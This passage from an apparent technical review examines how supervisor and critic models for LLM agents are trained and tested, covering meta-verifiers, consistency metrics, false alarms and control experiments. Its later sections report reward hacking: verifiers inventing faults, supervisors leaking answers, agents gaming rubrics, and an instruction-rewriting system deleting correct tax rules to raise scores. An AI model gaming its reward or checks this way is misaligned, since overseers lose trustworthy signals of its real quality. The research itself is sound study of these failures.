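All of these methods reward the supervisor for results, so a false critique can still earn full reward. A supervisor might object to a correct step, prompt the worker to start again, and be rewarded when the new attempt succeeds. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't solve this, because the supervisor can correctly judge that an answer is wrong and still invent the reason.

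Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem with mathematical proofs. Their supervisor, called a verifier, lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a collection of proofs by the same standard, and the verifier at first earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ is the experts'. If a proof deserved 0.5 because of a gap in its last step, the verifier could award 0.5, complain about a non-existent error in the first step and earn the maximum.

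The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on analyses that experts had graded. It reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, then judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. The new reward multiplies the parts together:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the verifier gives both an analysis and a score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the parts are multiplied, a grade of 0 for an invented fault makes the whole reward 0, however accurate the score. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier was also used in training, some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this meta-verifier grades highly.

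A second checker may need a third, but Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The same argument justifies having a supervisor in the first place. The verifier has to examine every step of a long proof to find the gap, whereas the meta-verifier has to examine only the steps that the verifier flags. The meta-verifier therefore protects against false alarms but not against faults that the verifier missed.

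The researchers run the verifier many times to reduce oversights. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a subtle fault and the analyses are independent, eight analyses will all miss it about 6% of the time. But the same model tends to make the same mistakes, so the real miss rate would be higher.

This also lets the researchers keep the verifier up to date. In each round, they train the verifier and then use its scores to train a model that writes proofs. The improved writer produces proofs whose faults are harder to spot, and these become new training material for the verifier. To label a new proof, the researchers collect many analyses of it and have the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts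 or discarded. In the last two rounds, this process replaced expert labeling completely.

The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. It used a large search, writing many proofs for each problem and checking each proof up to 64 times, so we can't tell from the score how much the better verifier contributed. The result still shows that a supervisor trained mostly on automatic labels can be reliable enough to guide a very strong worker, at least in mathematics, where people largely agree on what counts as a fault. In customer service or medicine, a meta-verifier would also have to decide whether omitting a courtesy or failing to order a test was a fault at all.

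### What training a supervisor costs

Much of the training time goes to running the worker. ECHO increased training time by 11% to 25%, and writing the critiques accounted for only a small part of that increase. In a typical WebShop round of 327 seconds, the supervisor spent 10 seconds writing and the worker spent 272 seconds on its restarts. Plain GRPO also runs the worker several times per task, so the total rises little. These timings don't include the memory needed to train a second model of the same size.

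The comparison is less favourable when developers can reach the frozen worker only through a paid service, because every restart costs money. Asawa and colleagues calculate that training on 200 examples, with eight pieces of advice for each and 20 passes through the data, takes 32,000 calls to the worker. They expected this to cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, so they trained their advisors with cheap workers and then used the trained advisors with stronger ones. This worked well for the tax calculations.

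If developers can change the worker's parameters, training the worker directly is usually the better first step. On MuSiQue with passages supplied, the worker scored 49.69% after direct training, slightly above the 46.88% it reached with Caddie's help, and the trained worker needs no supervisor when it runs. Asawa and colleagues found the same when they taught a model to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. Direct training raised its score from 31.17 to 42.38, while a trained advisor raised it to 38.98. A supervisor makes most sense when developers can't change the worker's parameters or when direct training has stopped helping.

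Caddie also requires developers to put the worker back in exactly the same situation 16 times, so that they can compare 16 critiques fairly. This is easy if the worker only searches a fixed collection of documents, because they can replay its earlier searches. With a programming agent, they would have to save and restore any files it may have changed and any programs it may have started. For the shop's agent, they would need a separate copy of the order system for each of the 16 runs. Developers can't copy or reset some outside services, so they often have to do this kind of training in a simulation.

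## Testing whether the supervised agent became more reliable

Most of the scores in the earlier sections are average success rates. A shop that hands its returns to an agent also needs to know whether the agent will decide the same case the same way tomorrow, whether criticism makes it abandon correct decisions, how it handles unfamiliar requests, and how it performs without the supervisor. The average success rate can rise while any of these gets worse.

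### Average success and consistency

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k separate tries. If the agent has a probability $p_i$ of solving task $i$ on any one try, and there are $M$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,k}$$

Two agents that both succeed in 80% of their attempts can have different pass^4 scores. If the first has an 80% chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the second always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 0.80. The shop can find out which requests the second agent fails and send them to staff, but the first agent might give any customer the wrong answer.

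Developers don't know $p_i$, so they run each task several times and count the successes. If an agent solves a task in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of those runs, and in 15 of them all four succeed. The estimated chance that four runs all succeed is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this method overestimates consistency on average.

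*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a supervisor that directed and reviewed a coding agent on three steps of a particle physics analysis, running each step 219 times. The pair succeeded 58%, 88% and 74% of the time. Consistency falls quickly over repeated runs, so the chance of four successes in a row is only about 11%, 60% and 30%. Every trial included the supervisor, so the results measure the pair's reliability but not the supervisor's contribution to it.

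Consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is reliable. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop. Before training, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 7.2% of attempts and had a pass^4 (the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task) of 6.1%, so its results were very consistent even though it usually failed.

### How criticism can make a good worker worse

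A supervisor helps when the worker repairs wrong answers and does harm when the worker breaks right ones. If the worker's accuracy is $a$, the share of wrong answers repaired is $r$ and the share of right answers broken is $d$, the accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a + r(1-a) - d\,a$$

Suppose a supervisor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The worker corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and changes 30% of the flagged right answers to wrong ones, so $r$ is 0.35 and $d$ is 0.03. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from each of two workers.

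| | Worker at 80% | Worker at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 70 | 17.5 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers broken | 24 | 28.5 |
| Right after revision | 846 | 939 |

The weaker worker improves to 84.6%, while the stronger one falls to about 93.9%. The supervisor is equally good in both cases, but the stronger worker makes fewer errors for it to catch and gives more right answers that it might object to. Supervision stops helping once the worker's accuracy on its own reaches $r/(r+d)$, or about 92.1%.

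The supervisor's verdicts are right 89% of the time for the stronger worker, where it does harm, and 86% of the time for the weaker one, so the harm can't be detected from its accuracy alone.

A supervisor can also raise an agent's average while making it less reliable. Suppose the supervisor reviews the agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. This agent's average also rises to 84.6%, but each task it used to solve every time now has a 3% chance of failing on each try, and the tasks it never solved now succeed only 35% of the time. If these chances are independent across tries, pass^4 falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

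Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derived the same break-even condition and tested it on agents mid-task. Their supervisor was a small model that predicted whether an attempt would fail. If failure looked likely, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Neither is a written critique, so the size of the effects may not carry over to supervisors that write critiques.

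Shown a step from a failing attempt and one from a successful attempt, the supervisor rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% under the least harmful of four versions of the system. Another agent's rate stayed at 70.3% under its best version. A supervisor 23 times larger predicted failure no better, and even perfect predictions would have added only an estimated 4 to 8 points. The agent's ability to cope with interruptions mattered more than the supervisor's accuracy.

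They recommend a pilot on 50 tasks, with and without the supervisor, to estimate the share of failures it recovers ($r$) and the share of successes it loses ($d$). For Qwen3-8B in the household simulation ALFWorld, these were 12% and 56%, so intervention should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the pilot tasks, and in the full test of 202 tasks the warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but the 56% is a rough figure because a run of 50 tasks contains only about five successes. With a good agent, there would be too few failures to estimate $r$.

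Both rates also include random variation. If the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task repeats all its tasks without a supervisor, on average 16% will go from right to wrong and 16% from wrong to right. A study that counts harmful changes between separate attempts therefore needs a second unsupervised run for comparison.

### False alarms before each action

In CAST, the supervisor checks each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out. It looks for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools, and sends any objection back to the agent. Saeidi and colleagues tested the same agent, Qwen3-32B, with several different supervisors and averaged the results over four kinds of customer service.

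| Supervisor | Average success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| CAST supervisor, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST supervisor, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three prompted supervisors made the agent worse on both measures, probably because of false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged about two-thirds of the correct actions it judged. Of all the actions it judged, 46.8% were correct but flagged, and 24.0% were correct and allowed to pass. The CAST supervisors flagged about 18% and 15% of correct actions.

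Even a 15% false-alarm rate is high for a long conversation. If an agent takes 20 correct actions and the supervisor's errors are independent, the supervisor has a 96% chance of objecting to at least one. The agent can still succeed despite some false alarms by keeping its original action or choosing an equally good one.

With the CAST supervisors, pass^4 rose while average success barely changed, so the agent must have become more reliable on some tasks and less likely to solve others. This is an improvement for a shop that can route the hard requests to staff, but it may not be for one that can't.

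### Teaching a worker to keep its right answers

Training can change the worker's tendency to abandon right answers, which the arithmetic treats as fixed. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, then answer again after a challenge. The challenges were ready-made messages that expressed disagreement or support or asked for a check, and contained nothing about the question. On the biology questions, even the much larger Qwen3-Max lost accuracy, correcting 8 wrong answers but abandoning 12 of its 88 right ones.

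ReCrit bases the model's reward on both its first and second answers: +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one, +0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. Rewarding the model only for a right second answer would not distinguish correcting a wrong answer from keeping a right one, or abandoning a right answer from being wrong both times. The penalty for staying wrong is small because a larger one encouraged the model to change its answers whether or not it had a reason to.

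The table shows the average results for a 9-billion-parameter model as the researchers added each part. All figures are percentages of the whole set of questions.

| Training | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Separate rewards for each change | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
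| The same, with tuned weights | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| The same, plus a final review | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

With the final-answer reward, the model changed more answers from wrong to right but also more from right to wrong. These changes almost cancelled out, so they can't be seen from accuracy alone. The separate rewards more than doubled the useful changes and only slightly increased the harmful ones. Tuning the weights then reduced the harmful changes.

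The last row calls for more caution. It adds a final review, in which another model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons again before choosing. The review raised the average but turned many more right answers into wrong ones. With it, the system lost 9.8% of the answers it first got right, compared with 3.6% without it and 5.9% for the untrained model. If these rates held for stronger models, the system would start to lower accuracy once about 72% of first answers were right, or about 81% without the review.

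Training hardly changed the accuracy of the model's first answers, which rose from 45.29% to 46.63%. Almost all of the improvement came from the second turn. Since the challenges had no content, a worker can evidently learn to benefit a good deal from just being told to look again.

### Separating the critique from everything that comes with it

A supervised agent gets extra computation, a reason to reconsider and, in some studies, information from the official score. Any of these might improve its work even if the critique were useless, so a fair test has to control for them.

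#### Fresh attempts

An attempt, a critique and a revision take roughly three calls to a model, which the developer could instead use for three fresh attempts and a majority vote. On yes-or-no questions, the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would then reach 89.6%, compared with 84.6% with the supervisor in the worked example. The agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks would gain nothing, because it would make the same mistake three times. Fresh attempts are therefore a strong alternative to supervision when errors are random, but help little when the worker lacks some knowledge or habit.

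At three stages of ECHO's training, Li and colleagues compared attempts made with critiques to fresh attempts. After a first attempt at each task, the worker made eight more, either with or without critiques. The researchers averaged the eight scores and subtracted the first attempt's score.

| Environment | Stage | Gain from fresh attempts | Gain with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | 0.81 | 6.54 |
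| WebShop | Middle | 0.59 | 5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | 0.23 | 7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | 0.43 | 3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | 0.34 | 3.78 |

The critiques clearly had an effect that repetition didn't. But a fresh attempt is a weaker baseline than it looks. The same worker made the first attempt and the fresh ones, so the expected difference between them is zero, and the small gains in the third column are mostly due to chance. Fresh attempts become useful when the system can choose among them. A worker that succeeds 30% of the time on every task has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight tries.

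ECHO's supervisor sees the official score, so a fairer baseline would also use the score, by keeping the best of the eight attempts. Neither method would work in this form in live use, where the official score isn't available. A control that would take less compute is to give the worker its score and tell it to try again. This would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the supervisor's diagnosis.

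#### Checking that the revision fixed the named fault

If a critique works by identifying a fault, the next attempt should be free of that fault. To check this, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the first attempt, the critique and the new attempt, and asked whether the new attempt had fixed the fault the critique identified. The model could answer yes, no or unclear, and was told to ignore whether the attempt succeeded overall. This audit measured the rise from about 75% to more than 90% during ECHO's training.

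These percentages leave out the unclear cases. They also lack a baseline, because the researchers didn't audit fresh attempts in the same way. A worker that makes a certain mistake in a quarter of its attempts will avoid it 75% of the time without any critique. The rise during training is harder to explain by luck, although a worker that got better overall would also repeat fewer mistakes. Running the same audit on attempts made without a critique would take little work and resolve much of this uncertainty.

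#### An untrained supervisor

Comparing a trained supervisor with an untrained copy shows how much the training added. Polezhaev and colleagues made this comparison for Caddie and also tried Kimi K3 as a prompted supervisor. In the table, "passages" and "Wikipedia" are the two versions of the MuSiQue question test. For the shop and airline, the last column shows results for the Caddie supervisor trained on Wikipedia searches.

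| Worker and task | Alone | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Wikipedia | 10.38% | 16.06% | 19.19% | 21.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 23.79% | 20.24% | 30.22% | 49.72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, passages | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3, passages | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shop | 50.31% | 53.75% | 59.69% | 58.12% |
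| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.38% | 74.38% | 62.50% | 78.12% |

For the small worker searching Wikipedia, an untrained copy of the supervisor produced more than half of the improvement, so a comparison with no supervisor would have overstated the effect of training. On household tasks, the untrained copy made results slightly worse, and nearly all of the improvement came from training.

Prompted supervisors often hurt the stronger workers. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 38.56% to 30.19% when it advised itself. As a supervisor for Qwen3.8-27B, it raised success on the shop's tasks from 50.31% to 59.69% but lowered it on the airline's from 74.38% to 62.50%. The break-even arithmetic fits the Qwen3.8-27B results well, since that worker was already good at the airline tasks and had more right answers to lose. It fits Kimi K3's own result less well, because a worker at 38.56% has plenty of errors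 to repair. Kimi K3 may have turned an unusually large share of its right answers into wrong ones. Advice to keep checking could also have made it reach the test's token limit before finishing.

A supervisor trained in a different setting can still make an agent perform worse. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried Agent-RRM, which other researchers had trained to critique finished attempts. When it gave advice partway through airline tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 74.38% to 49.38%. The airline test has only 20 tasks, each run eight times, but a 25-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

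Small choices in a test's design can change whether a supervisor appears to help or harm the worker. On the passages task, Qwen3-4B working alone had a success rate of 21.56%. A single critique from one Caddie supervisor lowered that to 17.75% when given at step 3 but raised it to 30.88% when given at step 4.

Polezhaev and colleagues also found that attempts in which the worker asked for help succeeded more often than attempts at the same tasks without a supervisor. They warn that this doesn't prove the advice caused the success, because the worker chose when to ask. For example, a worker that asks for a final check just before answering has already got past the earlier steps where it could have failed. The safer comparison includes every attempt in which the worker had access to the supervisor, whether or not it asked for help.

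#### An empty or random critique

An empty critique might tell the worker only to check its work and try again. A random critique is a real one written for a different task, so the shop's agent might receive advice about changing a flight, in the length and tone of a useful critique. If either helps the worker as much as the supervisor's own critiques do, the supervisor's diagnosis contributed nothing.

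The ReCrit results show why this control is worth running. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.80% on the earth science questions with its first answers and 58.00% with its second, although the challenge in between contained no information. Without the control, the whole 19-point gain could have been attributed to a supervisor's feedback, even if that feedback were plausible nonsense. Critique-GRPO ran a version of this control, and its step-by-step critiques led to far more correct revisions than a message saying only that the answer was wrong.

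### After removing the supervisor, and on new tasks

In CAST, Saeidi and colleagues tested the trained workers both with and without the supervisor. Qwen3-32B first made five attempts at each of 500 shop tasks. Other models labelled every action as valid or faulty, with reasons, and the researchers fine-tuned the supervisor on those labels. Qwen3-32B then repeated the tasks with the supervisor checking its actions, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller workers on the successful attempts. For comparison, they fine-tuned other workers on successful attempts made without a supervisor.

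The table gives average success followed by pass^4. The workers trained only on shop tasks, so the airline tasks were new to them.

| Worker | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2% / 6.1% | 32.5% / 24.0% |
| 4B, trained without critiques | 27.6% / 12.2% | 13.5% / 8.0% |
| 4B, CAST | 26.1% / 16.5% | 19.0% / 12.0% |
| 4B, CAST, with supervisor | 28.3% / 9.6% | 27.5% / 10.0% |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1% / 5.2% | 13.5% / 8.0% |
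| 8B, trained without critiques | 27.6% / 12.2% | 14.0% / 6.0% |
| 8B, CAST | 30.0% / 14.8% | 9.5% / 6.0% |
| 8B, CAST, with supervisor | 29.8% / 13.0% | 20.5% / 12.0% |

On the shop tasks, both sizes of worker were more consistent after training with critiques than after training without them, even with the supervisor removed, but the margins were small. The 4B worker solved 19 of 115 tasks in all four tries, compared with 14 when trained without critiques, and the 8B worker solved 17, compared with 14.

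Both workers were also more consistent on the shop tasks without their supervisor than with it, possibly because training had made them more likely to change their actions when criticized. After criticism, CAST workers kept their original action about half as often as untrained models did. That helps when the criticism is right, but a false alarm can then turn a correct action into a mistake.

On the airline tasks, the 4B worker's pass^4 fell from 24% before training to 12% after it, or from 12 of the 50 tasks to 6. Training without critiques lowered it further, to 8%, so the narrow range of training tasks probably caused the drop and the critiques probably limited it. A developer who tested only the shop tasks would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

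Bringing the supervisor back doubled the 8B worker's pass^4 on airline tasks, from 6% to 12%. On telecom tasks, the same pair reached 27.8%, compared with 5.6% for the untrained worker. The telecom test has only 18 tasks, so these figures correspond to five tasks and one task.

### Errors in teams of agents

Research on agent teams offers related evidence, although it concerns using models rather than training them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In a centralised team, one agent assigns work to the others and checks what they return. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

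The researchers report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks, centralised teams in 46.3% and independent teams in 37.0%. Independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

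Central checking seems to have prevented most of the harm of splitting up the work, but on average it didn't make a team better than one agent. Results varied widely by task. Centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents can study separate documents in parallel, but cut it from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. The coordinating agent both divides the work and checks it, so neither result isolates the effect of supervision.

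Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same token budget, a control that most studies of supervision lack. But they also report that centralised teams achieved about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, which shouldn't happen if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded equally often.

They found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The break-even point in the worked example was much higher, at 92.1%, but splitting up a task adds overhead that reviewing an answer doesn't. Both cases are reasons to measure the worker alone before adding anything to it.

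Some developers count the errors that supervisors catch. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which critics can veto other agents' work, and reports that it intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. Because a critic that vetoed everything would intercept every error, this figure is useful only alongside the number of good drafts the critics rejected and the share of final answers that were right.

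### Which studies ran which controls

The table covers studies in which a supervisor or critic gave written feedback. "Yes" in the first results column means the researchers also trained a worker without critiques, and "Yes" in the last means they tested a worker without a supervisor. A dash means the study's main results don't include the comparison. None of the studies ran all five comparisons, and none used critiques written for a different task.

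| Study | Training without critiques | Fresh attempts or equal computation | Untrained supervisor | Empty or minimal critique | Test without supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (MAP) | Partly, in ablation charts | – | – | – | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (Critique-GRPO) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues (self-distillation) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (ECHO) | Yes | Yes, without choosing the best | Yes, frozen during training | – | Yes |
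| Polezhaev and colleagues (Caddie) | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Saeidi and colleagues (CAST) | Yes | – | Yes, larger prompted models | – | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues (ReCrit) | Yes | – | – | All its critiques were of this kind | Yes, first answers |
| Kim and colleagues (agent teams) | No training | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Gendreau-Distler and colleagues (physics analysis) | No training | – | – | – | – |

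## How supervision fails and how it is gamed

Suppose that after a month of supervised training, the shop's agent still offers a refund for a kettle that arrived 43 days ago. It may be ignoring correct critiques or following a returns rule that someone entered incorrectly. These problems need different fixes, but the success rate would look the same in both cases.

### Correct criticism that the worker doesn't use

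In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal criticism and measured how much of it the models used. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the right answer and, for some tests, the full solution. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the critiques of them in the prompt.

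Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered nine sets of questions over several rounds of feedback. Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models scored below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback they received. They fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

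The critiques did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But a grading model attributed 63% to 100% of the questions that the two versions of Claude never got right, depending on the test, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance". Some of it may be inability, since a model can accept that it multiplied wrongly and then multiply wrongly again. But some of it does seem to be resistance. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that they had already learned were wrong, when they could have found the answer by elimination.

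The researchers found no link with the model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so when one model gets stuck, a developer could try passing the question to another.

Newer results are more encouraging, though they concern repairing flawed responses rather than solving hard problems. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of faults that a large model fixed in realistic examples from 70% to 89%. For a small model, the share rose from 26% to 53%.

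How a system delivers the critique also matters. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams built from the same model on 4,181 competition maths problems. In one, a reviewer sent advice to a separate solver. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
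| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The more accurate critic had much less effect. The teams differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Within the reviewer team, putting the advice into the solver's working context helped somewhat. Making the solver acknowledge each critique, which it can evidently do without acting on it, lowered accuracy.

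Developers can detect this failure by recording whether the answer changes after a correct critique, and whether the change fixes the fault. Jiang and colleagues tried making the model's answers more random, which barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but still left scores below the target. Training looks more promising. Xu and colleagues used ReCrit to teach a model to make more useful revisions, and ECHO's worker learned to fix the fault identified in the critique more often. A worker that becomes more likely to change its answers may also abandon more correct ones, so developers need to measure both effects.

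### A supervisor that hands over the answer

A worker can also follow its supervisor too closely. A supervisor rewarded for the worker's success can earn that reward most reliably by solving the task itself and letting the worker copy the solution. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a supervisor on maths problems, this answer leakage began after a few hundred training steps.

Group-relative advantages encourage this. Suppose the supervisor writes four critiques of a maths attempt, and the worker continues five times from each:

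| Critique | Successes out of 5 | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete correct solution | 5 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| General advice | 3 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Other general advice | 2 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Complete wrong solution | 0 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

Training most strongly reinforces the supervisor for giving the correct solution and most strongly discourages it from giving a wrong one, just as if it were being trained to solve the problems itself. If the worker always copies the supervisor's solution, the supervisor's expected reward is its own accuracy at the task. Advice that leaves the worker any chance of failure can't earn a higher expected reward than a correct solution.

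A worker that copies the supervisor's answers learns little for the next customer, though a shop that only wants the right decision today may not mind. A supervisor that has learned to solve problems may also be no help to a worker that already solves them better. Critiques that contain final answers are an obvious sign of leakage. Another is a combined score that stays close to the supervisor's score alone, whichever worker it advises.

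Tasks that require fresh information limit leakage, but requiring tools is not enough to prevent it. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' shop tasks, the worker had already collected the necessary facts and only had to make the decision. The supervisor then told it exactly which function to call and which item to return.

A filter can remove some leaks. Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer when it appeared in full, but kept the intermediate steps, which can give away nearly as much. One version of the system in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* has a critic that drops any point containing the reference answer, unless the worker's solution already contains it. A filter that searches for "43 days" would still miss "six weeks and a day". Testing the worker alone, and the supervisor with a different worker, is more reliable than filtering because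 it measures the harm directly.

### A guideline that rewards the wrong thing

A supervisor can apply a guideline correctly and still train the worker to do worse work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using another model to grade each answer against a rubric. The grader was fairly accurate, agreeing with a panel of three leading models on 92% of rubric items.

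The panel then compared answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

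The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to getting facts right or avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "should contain" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation well. Similarly, if a returns rubric gives points for mentioning the 30-day limit, store credit and the customer's options, the shop's agent could learn to recite the whole policy and still make the wrong offer.

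A guideline can also be wrong outright. Wahi describes an import error that labelled contracts compliant when they lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge marked its answer wrong. The system that rewrites the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules, which raised the score and made the agent worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that training on reversed rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did more gradual damage.

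The warning sign is that compliance with the rubric rises but people or models judging without it see no improvement, so comparing answers without the rubric should be a routine test. In *Checking the Checkers*, training with rubrics based on reference answers produced a model that scored 35.9 on the medical test HealthBench, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults, but they haven't tested this. Wahi's case suggests that a person should also review any rule the agent keeps breaking before the agent is trained to obey it.

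### Gaming and over-optimisation

A worker games its supervisor when it gets more approval without doing better work. Training can produce this even if the worker doesn't intend it, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores highly, including behavior the supervisor scores highly by mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model as the "true" judge. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models to please the smaller ones. The smaller model's score, called the proxy score, kept climbing. The true score rose at first, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

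$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors outweigh that help. The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, it reaches 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. By the time $d$ reaches 7.4, the true score has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy score may be higher than ever.

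Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. A penalty for drifting from the original model only had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from that model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge. The law they derived, which includes the amount of data used to train the proxy, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

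#### Language models as graders

Experiments in 2026 found the same curve with language models that grade against written rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

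Consistently stricter grading by Claude would not explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, because it would only shift Claude's whole curve down.

To fix this, the researchers ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion reliably earned a reward. They scored all attempts at a question on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair. The table gives Claude's scores as percentages.

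| Training | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
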